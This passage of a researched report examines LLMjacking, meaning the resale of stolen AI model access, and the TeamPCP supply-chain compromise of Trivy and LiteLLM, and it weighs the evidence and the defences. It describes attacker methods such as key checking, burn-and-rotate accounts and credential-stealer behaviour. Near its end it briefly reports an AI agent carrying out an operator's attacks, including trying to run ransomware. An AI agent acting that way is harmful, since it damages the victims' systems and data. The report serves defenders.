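Someone who only writes software may also face less legal risk. Microsoft accuses Fiz, Drago and Asakuri of breaking into its computers and using up money in its customers' accounts. It names CG-Dot in only two of its seven claims, for racketeering and for trafficking in tools that get around copyright protections. This may be partly because CG-Dot's version of the relay was made for Google's cloud, and Microsoft can't sue over a break-in at Google. But the trafficking claim shows that a developer can be sued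 without being accused of using a stolen Microsoft key.

Unlike free software, a relay depends on an address where customers can reach it, and a court can order that address seized. The seizure did not affect copies of de3u or the relay that people had already downloaded. Microsoft told the court that the defendants would probably resume their attacks if they obtained more keys.

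## The resale market for stolen model access

Microsoft's filings against Storm-2139 gave no prices for stolen access. Investigators have since found access sold for as little as 3% of the official rate, a shop that charges about half the official rate, and an "unlimited" plan for $60 a month. They know much less about how many people buy stolen access or how much the sellers earn.

### A shop for half-price AI

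*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a supply chain that begins with scanning the internet and ends with selling access at a discount. Cohen and Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, set up decoys that looked like badly configured AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

In their account, a scanner looks for open model servers and gateways. A checker then tries placeholder keys that developers sometimes forget to replace, lists the available models and tests the quality of their answers. An online shop sells the access, covering more than 30 AI providers, at 40% to 60% below the official price. The shop advertises on Discord and Telegram and takes cryptocurrency and PayPal. PayPal can identify account holders and freeze their money, so the operator may be careless, or may think of the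 business as a discount service in a legal grey area.

Pillar calls this the first LLMjacking campaign with a commercial marketplace that anyone has traced to an operator, but that is true only among campaigns that start from exposed servers. Eleven months earlier, Microsoft had named four alleged members of Storm-2139 and accused the group of reselling access.

Cohen and Fogel's longer report attributes the 35,000 sessions to several threat actors. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* attributes all the sessions to the one operation, an easy mistake because Pillar's shorter post introduces the operation and the total together. Pillar doesn't say how many sessions belonged to the shop's supply chain. It also gives an average of 972 sessions a day over 40 days, but at that rate 35,000 sessions would take only 36 days.

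### How well the evidence connects the scanner, the checker and the shop

The best evidence about the shop's operator is its administration page, which displayed the greeting "Hiii I'm Hecker". Cohen and Fogel also connect the shop to another AI service, which critics had publicly accused of knocking competitors offline. Both websites used the same Cloudflare name servers, which direct visitors to a site, and the same email security records. Cloudflare gives the same name servers to many unrelated customers, and email records can come from a common template. These matches support the connection but would not establish it on their own.

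The connection between the checker and the shop is weaker. Cohen and Fogel place both in one block of 256 internet addresses in the Netherlands. IPinfo, a company that catalogues internet addresses, lists a hosting firm as the block's owner, so unrelated customers may be using addresses in it. Pillar describes the host as "bulletproof", meaning it ignores complaints, and such a host would attract many kinds of attacker. In October 2026, CESNET, which runs the Czech academic network, listed another address in the block as a scanner. According to outside reports, that address probed almost 1,400 targets in one day.

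Cohen and Fogel link the checker to the scanning because the checks came, on average, two to eight hours after public scanning activity. They infer that the operator either watches the results of Shodan and Censys or runs its own scanner. If the operator only watches Shodan and Censys, it is a customer of two legal search engines, and the supply chain has no criminal scanner. The timing is hard to interpret because both services scan continuously, so a visitor who arrived at random could easily come a few hours after a scan. Comparing the timing of the checks with that of unrelated visits to the decoys would have made the evidence stronger.

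Nobody has shown that the shop sold what the checker found. If the shop had resold access to one of the decoys, its customers' requests would have arrived there, but Cohen and Fogel report none. An exposed Ollama server also couldn't have supplied the best-known commercial models. To offer those, the shop would have needed open gateways, stolen keys or cheap accounts from somewhere else.

Pillar has probably found a real shop and a real campaign of checks, but its evidence that one business runs both is suggestive at best. As of October 2026, Pillar had not updated its post or added a reply from Hecker, who appears not to have replied publicly elsewhere. In February 2026, Crystal Morin of Sysdig cited the operation as confirmation that LLMjacking had become a commercial trade, as her firm had predicted in 2024. She added no new evidence, so the case still depends on Pillar's investigation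 alone.

### A separate search for connected tools

By late January, 60% of the attack traffic at Pillar's decoys came from people looking for MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect an AI model to tools and data. An MCP server may let a model read files, search a database, run commands or post messages in Slack. If the server doesn't require a login, a stranger who can reach it may be able to do the same things directly.

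Cohen and Fogel attribute this traffic to a different threat actor and found no confirmed connection with the shop. They think the attacker was preparing to move deeper into companies' networks. That is plausible, given what MCP servers can reach, but the decoys recorded only the search for targets. An open MCP server is a greater risk to its owner than an open model server, because an intruder who reaches a company's files can copy or change them, whereas stolen model use runs up a bill.

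### LLM Mixers and their suppliers

Google's evidence for a resale trade comes from break-ins at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant describe them in *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on November 2, 2026. Infor.pl notes that none were in Europe. Jamie Collier of Google told journalists that his colleagues had seen only a handful of such cases at the start of the year and now saw "a real ecosystem".

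The LLM Mixers that resell stolen access relay customers' requests to AI models, measure each customer's use for billing, and hide where the requests came from. Much of the software is free and was written to help companies manage their own AI accounts. In one investigation, Google saw two separate groups coordinate the break-in and the resale, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. It is unclear how the groups shared the proceeds.

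One group of thieves, which Google calls UNC6993, entered a company's cloud through a badly configured service account key. (Google uses "UNC" for groups it has not fully identified.) The group used that access to reach an AI service, then tried to create more keys and switch on more services. The charges soon passed $100,000. Help Net Security reports that UNC6993 also ran a fake website that invited people to join a group of AI users. The site tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active session token, the secret a website uses to recognize someone who has already logged in. The thieves could then use a visitor's account without a password or a second login step.

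Some intruders built parts of the resale business inside the victim's own systems. One registered a web address that resembled the name of an internal company machine, then used it to pass the company's AI access to a resale service. The name would have made the traffic look routine at a glance in the logs. Another set up public relays in a victim's cloud and offered several leading models under its own brand, so the victim paid for the reseller's servers as well as the models.

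The security firm CrowdStrike found a similar case in May 2026, which Shivam describes in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. The attacker had a long-lived key to a cloud account but could not use its AI models at first. They obtained temporary credentials, gave themselves more permissions and completed the provider's requirements for model access. They then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, more than 1,600 a second, before the provider's limits slowed them down. The attacker appeared to be routing many of these requests through the account for customers.

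This is some of the best evidence of demand, because customers seem to have been waiting when the new access became available. It doesn't show how many customers there were, because one customer's program can send thousands of requests, and CrowdStrike also sees attackers who run up charges to hurt the victim.

### How the thieves keep their access

A mixer needs keys that keep working, so the thieves try to keep a way back in after the victim cancels one. Several created extra accounts, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing cloud bills, which an administrator investigating a sudden charge might well have trusted.

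Another attacker signed victims up for pay-as-you-go contracts and chose expensive models. The provider limited how many requests each account could send, so the attacker kept creating service accounts, using them briefly and deleting them. Google calls this "burn and rotate". The attacker also tracked the victims' charges on the provider's billing page, presumably to judge how soon someone would notice.

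One intruder exploited a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway, CVE-2026-40217, to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. Companies issue ordinary keys that let an employee or program use certain models within set limits. An administrator can usually change those limits and create more keys, so the leak of one ordinary key could expose everything the gateway reaches. The flaw was a mistake in LiteLLM's own code, unlike the credential stealer that TeamPCP planted in the software. The French technology site Le Café du Geek, which points out that Google does not say which versions have the flaw, advises owners to check with the developers.

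### A $60 plan and a million-dollar bill

Mandiant saw total bills of up to $1 million and charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. In 2024, Sysdig could only calculate that losses of this size were possible. Companies that hire incident responders such as Mandiant are likely to have had worse losses than most. Some coverage exaggerates how quickly the charges build up. TechRadar writes that costs can reach six digits in six minutes, while Google refers to large spikes "in a matter of hours".

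The most detailed example involves a mixer called Jet Night. It offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, supposedly with the most advanced models, while a comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250. A thief who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours. The victim's charges came to nearly $1 million. Rounding both numbers gives:

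- $1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 calls = $2 a call
- 500,000 calls ÷ 28,800 seconds = about 17 calls a second

Two dollars is a high average for one call. At the 2024 price of Claude 2, it would have paid for the model to read 250,000 tokens, about the length of a very long novel. Jet Night's customers may have been using programming agents, which can send large amounts of code with every request, or models that cost far more than Claude 2. The average would be lower if some of the charges came from outside the eight hours. Help Net Security attributes the whole bill to calls made in those hours, but Infor.pl is less clear.

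Covering that one bill would take about 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60. Google concludes from the gap between Jet Night's price and legal prices that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. This is probably right, but the stolen keys that fed the service are stronger evidence than the price gap. A flat-rate seller can charge little if most customers use little, and some resellers get cheap access without breaking into anything. Jet Night also announced several outages on Telegram, which Google attributes to victims finding the break-ins and cancelling their keys.

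### Why resale still pays

The victim is billed for the model use, so Jet Night pays only for a few servers, some advertising and a supply of keys. Its number of subscribers is unknown, but even 500 would bring in $30,000 a month. Hernández found that a stolen cloud account could be worth hundreds of dollars. If each account cost $300, a reseller with that income could buy a new one every day for $9,000 a month and still have most of its income left.

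An unlimited plan makes the waste worse because subscribers, unlike customers who pay by use, save no money by keeping their requests short. Jet Night's subscribers could send $2 calls all day at no extra cost to themselves or the seller.

Resale also gets more out of a stolen account than mining did. Sysdig estimated that TeamTNT earned $1 for every $53 its victims lost, or about two cents on the dollar. A reseller who charges by use at a 40% to 60% discount takes in 40 to 60 cents per dollar of the official price, 20 to 30 times as much. A model's answers are worth nearly as much to someone who bought stolen access as to anyone else. The comparison overstates resale's advantage, because a miner gets paid automatically while a reseller has to find and keep customers. But it helps explain why Google expects criminals to choose LLMjacking over cryptojacking.

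Some sellers charge much less. LB.ua reported that Google's researchers found discounts of up to 97% on access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. At that discount, a $200 subscription would cost $6, and a seller who charged by use would receive three cents for each dollar of usage at the official price, hardly more than they would earn from mining cryptocurrency. Such prices may be for accounts that the seller expects the provider to block soon. Some sellers promise a free replacement if that happens, so their prices have to cover the cost of several accounts per customer.

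The average price of AI accounts on the forums that Google watches more than doubled in 2026, even though the number of sellers rose sharply, ITmedia reports. Buyers especially wanted commercial models such as Claude and Gemini and programming tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. Demand may have grown faster than supply. Sellers may also be offering more company accounts, which criminals value more than private ones, and this could raise the average even if no one kind of account became more expensive.

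Sellers also trade in session tokens, like the ones UNC6993 collected. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, by the login software company Okta, reports that many vendors advertise them openly. Okta examined a batch of stolen data that included thousands of JSON Web Tokens, a common type of digital access pass. Nearly 18% of them contained readable names, phone numbers or email addresses. Even if a token has expired, a buyer could use those details to write a convincing phishing email.

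Hackers buy stolen access for more than its low price. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* explains that AI providers close accounts they connect with malicious activity, and that paying for an account leaves a trail for investigators. A hacker might therefore pay full price for stolen access, although the published discounts suggest that few have to.

### Pooled accounts, free trials and lawful relays

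Many cheap relays don't depend on break-ins. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, summarises Matt Lenhard's investigation of services that pool keys from many sources. Most of this trade seems to be in China. The resellers abuse free trials, or pass customers' requests through a company's unprotected support chatbot so the company pays for the answers. Some use stolen credit cards, or pay and then ask the bank to reverse the charge.

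*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes resellers who collect Anthropic's free credits, sell unused allowances, exploit discounts for students and companies, or split one subscription among several people. Some of these practices may be technically legal, and the customers may have no interest in crime. According to Willison, they want cheap tokens or models that aren't available in their country, and some collect the models' answers to train other models.

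Some relays are lawful. Kaspersky names OpenRouter, Poe and Hugging Face as services that give customers access to several providers, say which models they use and charge close to the official price.

| Source of the access | Who bears most of the cost | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys and accounts | The company that owns them | Illegal |
| Accounts opened with stolen cards | The cardholder, the bank or the AI provider | Illegal |
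| Free credits, unused allowances and shared subscriptions | Usually the AI provider | Unclear, and varies with the method |
| Accounts that an official aggregator pays for | The aggregator's customers | Lawful |

One relay can mix several of these sources, and customers can't easily tell which one supplied an answer. A large discount is suspicious but doesn't prove theft. Google traced stolen keys to Jet Night, but Pillar's published evidence doesn't show where the shop it describes got access to commercial models. Some of that access could have come from pooled accounts.

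Lawful and criminal services can't be told apart by their software either. According to SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, found that 11 of the 17 unofficial services they audited ran on one-api or a program derived from it, new-api. Both are legitimate tools for spreading requests over several accounts. SOCRadar also cites a count of eight public GitHub projects that openly help people resell access without permission. Together they have about 172,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The stars indicate wide interest, but they don't measure how many people use the projects or how many of those users are criminals.

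Mandiant named two of those eight projects as tools of UNC5673, a group it connects to China. Pooling would let such a group spread its work over many accounts, so losing one would matter less. The group could have opened the accounts itself or bought them from a grey-market dealer, so its use of pooling tools doesn't show that they were stolen. There is also no evidence that it resells access. Its use of these tools is better evidence that state-backed hackers have the same trouble with account limits and bans as other users.

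Unofficial relays also put their customers at risk. A relay can send a request to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. As evidence, *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cites CISPA's benchmark tests of a service sold as Gemini 2.5. The operator can also read everything that passes through the relay, including private code. SOCRadar reports that several collections of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face seem to come from relay logs, and that developers have used them to train other models.

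### Controls that limit the bill

Google recommends spending limits, spending alerts and a separate limit on requests for each model, according to Infor.pl. If the charges in the Jet Night case built up evenly over eight hours, they came to about $125,000 an hour, or $2,000 a minute. A $10,000 limit that shut off the service would have ended the theft in about five minutes. With only a $10,000 alert, the company would have lost another $125,000 if someone took an hour to respond.

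Many cloud budgets only send a warning unless the customer sets them up to cut off the service, so a company may wrongly think its spending is capped. If the company does set a hard limit and a thief reaches it, the company's own AI products stop working until someone restores them. That is a minor nuisance for a test project, but a business whose customers depend on the service may prefer a high limit, with staff ready at any hour to respond to an earlier alert.

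Limits on the number of requests slowed the attacker in CrowdStrike's case. They work less well if they apply to each service account separately, because a thief can keep creating new accounts, as the "burn and rotate" attacker did. A limit on the whole project or company is harder to get around.

Short-lived keys work best against people who find keys in old code or buy them on a forum, because a key that expires after an hour is useless by then. A mixer can't build a service on such keys either. They help less once an intruder is inside. A key that lasted a full day would have outlived the eight-hour burst, and UNC6993 tried to create its own keys, so companies also have to restrict who can issue them. Google advises companies to use different keys for different models, so that a leaked key for a simple tool doesn't give access to the most expensive model.

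Alerts based on spending miss the earliest signs, such as the tiny requests that thieves use to test keys. An alert for any newly enabled AI service would catch some intruders before they ran up a bill, and Google wants companies to treat the unauthorised enabling of such a service as a serious security incident. A finance department that relies on monthly statements will find the charge weeks too late. Morin recommends that security staff and accountants both look at unexpected jumps in AI costs.

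Collier recommends that staff log in with a hardware security key, which protects against stolen passwords. The key wouldn't have protected the people who pasted active session tokens into UNC6993's website, because they had already logged in.

Companies that don't use AI can block their cloud accounts from using AI services. This would have helped in the incidents where intruders switched on services the victims had left off, unless the stolen account also had permission to remove the block.

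## The LiteLLM compromise and the sale of stolen credentials

Resellers of model access need a steady supply of working keys. In March 2026 a threat actor called TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, hid a credential stealer in the latest version of LiteLLM, an AI gateway, and could collect keys from people who installed it. TeamPCP got into LiteLLM by first breaking into Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code.

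### One package and many keys

Developers often keep keys for several AI providers on the machine that runs LiteLLM, along with passwords for the company's cloud accounts and databases. A thief who tampers with the LiteLLM package can steal all of these from many companies at once.

NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports that the package was downloaded 95 million times in a month. The number of users is far smaller, because automated systems download the package each time they build or test a program. Many people who have LiteLLM did not choose to install it. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, other software, from simple scripts to coding agents, installs it as a component.

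### TeamPCP's earlier attacks on cloud systems

TeamPCP appeared in late 2025 and first attacked badly configured cloud systems. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), from Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, lists the group's targets as the dashboards of Ray clusters, along with Docker, Kubernetes and Redis, which TeamTNT had attacked years earlier. Researchers have linked TeamPCP to cryptojacking, ransomware and data theft. TeamPCP had therefore attacked AI infrastructure before it compromised LiteLLM, though it may have wanted the Ray clusters only for their computing power.

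Other criminals targeted the machines TeamPCP had hijacked. SentinelOne's *PCPJack* describes a worm that deletes TeamPCP's files from a cloud system and then steals the credentials there. SentinelOne's researchers first wondered whether someone was cleaning up infections as a public service, but dropped that idea when they saw that the worm reported to its operator whether it had replaced TeamPCP on each machine.

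TeamPCP is the clearest example so far of a group that attacked ordinary cloud systems and then moved on to AI software, though its members may have changed along the way. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, calls it a "peer community" of skilled individuals rather than a gang with one boss, according to Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026). The malware in Trivy contained the group's name, which Aqua Security thought could have been planted as a false flag. But Aqua found enough overlap with TeamPCP's older tools to make the attribution plausible, and TeamPCP later claimed responsibility.

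### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a mistake in the automated system that Trivy's developers use on GitHub to build and release the scanner, and stole a powerful access token. The developers disclosed the break-in on March 1 and replaced their credentials, but missed some.

The attackers used their remaining access on March 19. They released a tampered version of Trivy and also tampered with an add-on that many companies use to run Trivy automatically. A version label on GitHub can be moved to different code, and the attackers moved 76 of the add-on's 77 labels to their own. Companies that had picked an old version and changed nothing began running the attackers' program. It stole credentials before running the real scan, so the results looked normal. Aqua Security says it contained the attack in about three hours, although it lists the add-on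 as unsafe until the next morning.

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attackers' movement from one project to the next. From March 20 they spread a worm through npm, the main site for JavaScript packages. The worm stole developers' publishing tokens and released infected versions of the packages each token controlled. A script on the attackers' server wiped machines whose settings suggested they were in Iran, though this would have made the group no money. On March 22 the attackers got back into Aqua Security's systems and renamed 44 of its internal code repositories to advertise the break-in. The next day they tampered with KICS, a free scanner from the security company Checkmarx, and with two of the company's code editor extensions.

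The attackers reached LiteLLM on March 24. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses that let them in. LiteLLM's build system installed the Trivy scanner without specifying a version, so it could pick up the tampered one. It also ran the scan in the same environment as every other step, and it kept long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM in that environment, where the tampered scanner could read them.

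The attackers then uploaded two infected versions directly to PyPI, the site Python programmers install packages from. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code on GitHub, so a customer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

TeamPCP probably did not set out to attack an AI company. LiteLLM happened to use Trivy, as did Telnyx, a telephone software company whose package the group infected three days later. But once the group had LiteLLM's publishing token, it prepared the attack with some care, registering a web address that resembled LiteLLM's to receive the stolen data.

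### What the stealer did

In these attacks, TeamPCP used a credential stealer that Google Threat Intelligence Group calls SANDCLOCK. It took Amazon keys and GitHub tokens from build machines. The version in LiteLLM copied login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the program settings where developers commonly store AI keys. It encrypted the data and sent it to the lookalike address.

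It also installed a backdoor that checked regularly for new programs to run. If the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster and had enough permissions, the malware read the cluster's secrets and tried to install the backdoor on every node. Deleting the infected package therefore did not end the break-in, and Datadog warned companies not to treat deletion as a complete fix.

The first infected version, 1.82.7, ran the malware only when a program used LiteLLM's gateway component. The second, 1.82.8, appeared 13 minutes later and ran it whenever Python started, even in programs unrelated to AI. This change gave the attackers many more chances to steal data, but it also exposed the attack.

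### A crash reveals the malware

The malware ran its code in a new copy of Python. In version 1.82.8, each new copy started the malware again, creating more copies until the computer ran out of memory and crashed. This happened to an engineer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says that an add-on for Cursor, an AI code editor, had installed LiteLLM as a component. The engineer used Claude Code to help trace the crash to LiteLLM, and FutureSearch reported the malware to PyPI.

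The attackers tried to slow the response. Someone closed the public GitHub discussion of the problem as "not planned", and hundreds of bot accounts filled it with spam. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* attributes the closure to maintainers' accounts that the attackers had taken over.

If the malware had not had a bug, LiteLLM's users could easily have gone days without a warning. Trend Micro concludes that nobody would have noticed it at all, which is too strong. Someone reported the Telnyx malware, which used different code, within an hour and 45 minutes, although by then many researchers were looking for TeamPCP's next target.

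### Two and a half hours on PyPI

LiteLLM's developers and PyPI disagree about how long the infected versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which stops people installing a package. PyPI's figure is almost certainly right, because PyPI runs the site and Integrity360's timeline says FutureSearch found the malware at 11:48, after a 40-minute window would have closed. LiteLLM advised people to check anything installed up to 16:00, by which time the packages were gone.

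The download figures changed too. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported more than 40,000, and Shi's AI Notebook's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* gave a precise 46,996, for a window of 46 minutes. PyPI later counted over 119,000 in the full period. It used this number to estimate how many installations were at risk. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so:

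- 1,700 × 152 minutes = 258,400 expected installations
- 119,000 ÷ 258,400 = 46%

Slightly under half of all installations took whatever version was newest. The rest had mostly specified an older one and were safe.

Not every download led to stolen credentials. One company's build system may have downloaded the package hundreds of times that morning, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on a machine that never used the gateway component. People who ran LiteLLM as a central gateway from its official container image were probably the most valuable targets, but they were unaffected because that image uses fixed versions of its components. The attack mainly affected developers' computers and build systems.

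### Who lost what

Few organisations have said publicly that the LiteLLM attack affected them. FutureSearch was infected but says it lost no user data. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, acknowledged a breach. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security warnings, took this as confirmation that criminals were using the stolen credentials for data theft and extortion. Others had named AstraZeneca and Databricks as victims, but neither company had confirmed it at that point.

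The figures for exposure are much larger. The security firm CloudSEK found that the LiteLLM attack had collected secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, Krebs on Security reports. Australian police said TeamPCP's whole campaign affected more than 1,000 organisations and took over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). One attack can't have had more victims than the campaign it belonged to, so the two counts must measure different things. CloudSEK's count probably includes organisations whose keys leaked but who were not attacked afterwards.

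Sources also disagree about what the figure of 500,000 counts. The police use it for credentials, while *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign (March 2026)* (2026), a summary on a personal website, uses it for machines. The difference is large because one machine can hold dozens of credentials. The summary also reports that CERT-EU blamed TeamPCP, with high confidence, for taking 92 gigabytes from the European Commission's Amazon account. That break-in was part of the wider campaign, but the summary does not connect it to LiteLLM.

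### Turning credentials into money

TeamPCP had more stolen credentials than it could use. It sold some and shared others with groups that had more experience of extortion.

It sold AI credentials to other cybercriminal groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026), which gives no prices and names no buyers. LLM Mixers would be obvious customers, but nobody has publicly traced a key stolen in the LiteLLM compromise to one of them.

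TeamPCP also had partners. SecurityWeek reports that Vect, which rents out ransomware, announced on a hacking forum that it was working with TeamPCP, and that members of the extortion group Lapsus$ boasted about TeamPCP's next operations as if they knew the plans. Criminals have reasons to exaggerate such connections, but Google's investigators independently found that TeamPCP made money through ransomware and extortion gangs.

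TeamPCP brought in ShinyHunters to make money from the stolen data. In April 2026, ShinyHunters took the data and began extorting victims on its own, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Черв'як Shai-Hulud та вигадки ШІ*, which relays a report in WIRED. ShinyHunters then gave Google the complete logs of TeamPCP's private chats. A seller of stolen data has no legal remedy if a partner keeps the proceeds, and can't take back files the partner has copied.

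Wiz tracked how attackers used stolen keys inside victims' Amazon accounts, according to the website Fixed Intel. The attackers checked that a key worked, listed the systems it could reach, ran commands inside the victim's containers, and copied data in bulk from storage and databases. Wiz's findings concern data theft and include no sign of the attackers running AI models at the victims' expense. TeamPCP may have found that a company's data was worth more to an extortionist than its AI allowance was to a reseller. It could also have sold the company's AI keys separately.

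How much the group earned is unknown. Australian police allege that two men were "principal participants" who received cryptocurrency for their roles (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). One charge concerns proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more, but that figure is the threshold for the offence, not an estimate of income.

### AI coding tools become targets

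After March, TeamPCP kept infecting developers' software, and more of its targets were related to AI. The personal website youssef.pages.dev dates an attack on PyTorch Lightning, a package for training AI models, to April 30. RBC-Ukraine reports that the group also compromised software belonging to the French AI company Mistral and reached devices used by OpenAI's employees. In May, TeamPCP claimed to have accessed at least 3,800 of GitHub's own code repositories after a GitHub developer installed an infected extension.

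The May campaign used a self-spreading program called Mini Shai-Hulud. Larsen (2026) explains in *The Spice Must Not Flow* that the program planted material in the temporary storage that projects share on GitHub's build system, then took publishing tokens directly from the build machines' memory. TeamPCP used the tokens to release infected packages under the real developers' names.

DUSTMAKER, Google's name for a later TeamPCP credential stealer, also takes tokens from memory. TeamPCP uses the tokens to publish packages that pass automated trust checks. DUSTMAKER also adds or alters files in the hidden folders where AI coding assistants keep a project's settings. Developers seldom look in these folders, and the assistants change the files there so often that another change attracts no attention. SecurityWeek reports that Google counted more than half a dozen such methods aimed at AI tools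 and open-source development.

Google's analysts think AI has made supply-chain attacks easier in two ways. Companies have adopted many new open-source components for their AI systems, including MCP servers, and developers who write code faster with AI probably check other people's packages less. The adoption of new components is easy to observe, but the claim about developers is a reasonable guess. The LiteLLM compromise fits that guess only loosely, because a conventional build system had installed Trivy automatically.

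### Why give the worm away?

In May 2026, copies of the worm's source code appeared on GitHub under the description "A Gift From TeamPCP". The accounts that posted them seemed to be stolen, according to OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source*. TeamPCP then announced a joint contest with BreachForums, a criminal forum. Whoever used the code for the largest supply-chain attack, measured by downloads of the infected packages, would win $1,000 in Monero.

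Copies of the worm followed within days. TechNadu's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge in NPM Supply Chain* reports that OX Security found four malicious npm packages from other attackers. Only one was a copy of the worm, and another was a program for knocking websites offline. SecurityWeek also describes criminals adapting the code for new attacks. Nobody has published a count of victims that separates the imitators' attacks from TeamPCP's.

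TeamPCP sold stolen credentials, so it could presumably have sold the worm too instead of giving it away. Security Boulevard's *TeamPCP Takes Cover by Releasing Source Code on GitHub, Spurs Copycats* (2026) suggests that the group wanted to hide, since investigators find it harder to say who carried out an attack when many people use the same worm. SecurityWeek notes that the code also produces a different program each time someone builds it, so defenders can't recognise new copies from a sample of an old one. But the group put its name on the release and advertised a contest, so it was not trying very hard to avoid attention.

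Adrian Culley of the security firm SafeBreach sees the release as marketing for an access broker. In a Dark Reading article that Blizine (2026) reposted, he notes that the worm reports to TeamPCP's servers by default, so a contestant who left that setting unchanged would be stealing credentials for TeamPCP without pay. The group's own statements partly support this view. According to the security firm Dataminr, quoted by Krebs on Security, TeamPCP said it would buy any valuable access the contestants obtained and dismissed the $1,000 as a participation trophy. However, the first known clone reported to its own server, so at least one imitator was not sending stolen credentials to TeamPCP.

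The code may also have been hard to sell. According to Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido quoted by Help Net Security, an unknown attacker released the original Shai-Hulud in 2025 and TeamPCP cloned it. (Google credits TeamPCP with developing Shai-Hulud, presumably meaning the group's own version.) A buyer could also have passed the code on, as happened with AlienFox and Legion, so TeamPCP could earn more from a free tool that brought in more stolen access than from selling a few copies.

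Culley's explanation is the most convincing because it matches what the group said it would do. The group probably also wanted fame, since its members taunted victims on social media, sometimes before news outlets had reported the break-ins.

### Which defences worked

Specifying exact software versions protected the most people. It protected users of LiteLLM's official container image and probably most of the installations that PyPI counted as safe. Build tools need exact versions too. LiteLLM's developers had specified them for the components of their container image but not for Trivy. Version labels aren't always enough, because attackers can move them to different code, as they did with Trivy's. GitHub users can instead specify a fingerprint calculated from the code, which changes if anyone alters the code.

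PyPI recommends waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing a new release. This would have stopped both the LiteLLM attack and the Telnyx attack, which lasted three hours and 42 minutes. Waiting would also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to exempt those. GitHub and other platforms have since introduced short delays, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Australian Police Arrest Two Alleged Members of TeamPCP Hacking Group* (2026). If everyone waits, fewer users will discover malware by accident, as FutureSearch did, and detection will depend more on researchers who scan new packages.

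After the attacks, LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted short-lived publishing tokens, which a thief can't store for later use. Such tokens have helped less than expected; in May, Mini Shai-Hulud stole some from build machines and used them immediately. LiteLLM's plan to run its security scans and releases in separate environments addresses this theft more directly, because a tampered scanner couldn't reach a publishing token.

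Replacing stolen credentials works only if the victim replaces all of them. Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, learned this in March, after an incomplete replacement gave the attackers a second chance to attack it. In *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign*, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told organisations that had run an infected version to treat every secret on the affected systems as exposed. Replacing them all is a lot of work for a large company.

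A Google analyst had spent months gaining the trust of a TeamPCP member and had been inside the group's private chat since March, according to Infobae's *Un analista de Google se infiltró en una gran banda de hackers* (2026). The analyst found the server where the group kept its stolen credentials. There were too many victims to contact one by one, so Google sent hundreds of notices to Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud providers, which could cancel the keys before anyone used them. Neither Infobae nor RBC-Ukraine mentions similar notices to AI companies, whose keys LiteLLM's users also held. After ShinyHunters leaked the chats, TeamPCP expelled outsiders, including the analyst, whose identity it had not discovered.

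Google says it identified one suspect using an old alias and a personal Google Drive account that held automatic backups of the stolen data. It reported this to the FBI. On August 26, 2026, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, who face 14 charges between them. No court has yet tested the allegations. At the time of the arrests, police were still examining seized data and had not ruled out more arrests.

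## Ransomware and extortion aimed at model files

An extortionist who gains access to a company's AI models can encrypt them with malware called ransomware and demand payment for the key, or copy them and threaten to publish them. In July 2026, Sysdig reported two attacks by an operator it named JADEPUFFER, who left the technical work to an AI agent. In the second attack, the agent tried to run ransomware with a list of AI file types to encrypt. In the months before, Mandiant had handled several cases in which extortionists copied models and threatened to publish them.

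### A known flaw in Langflow

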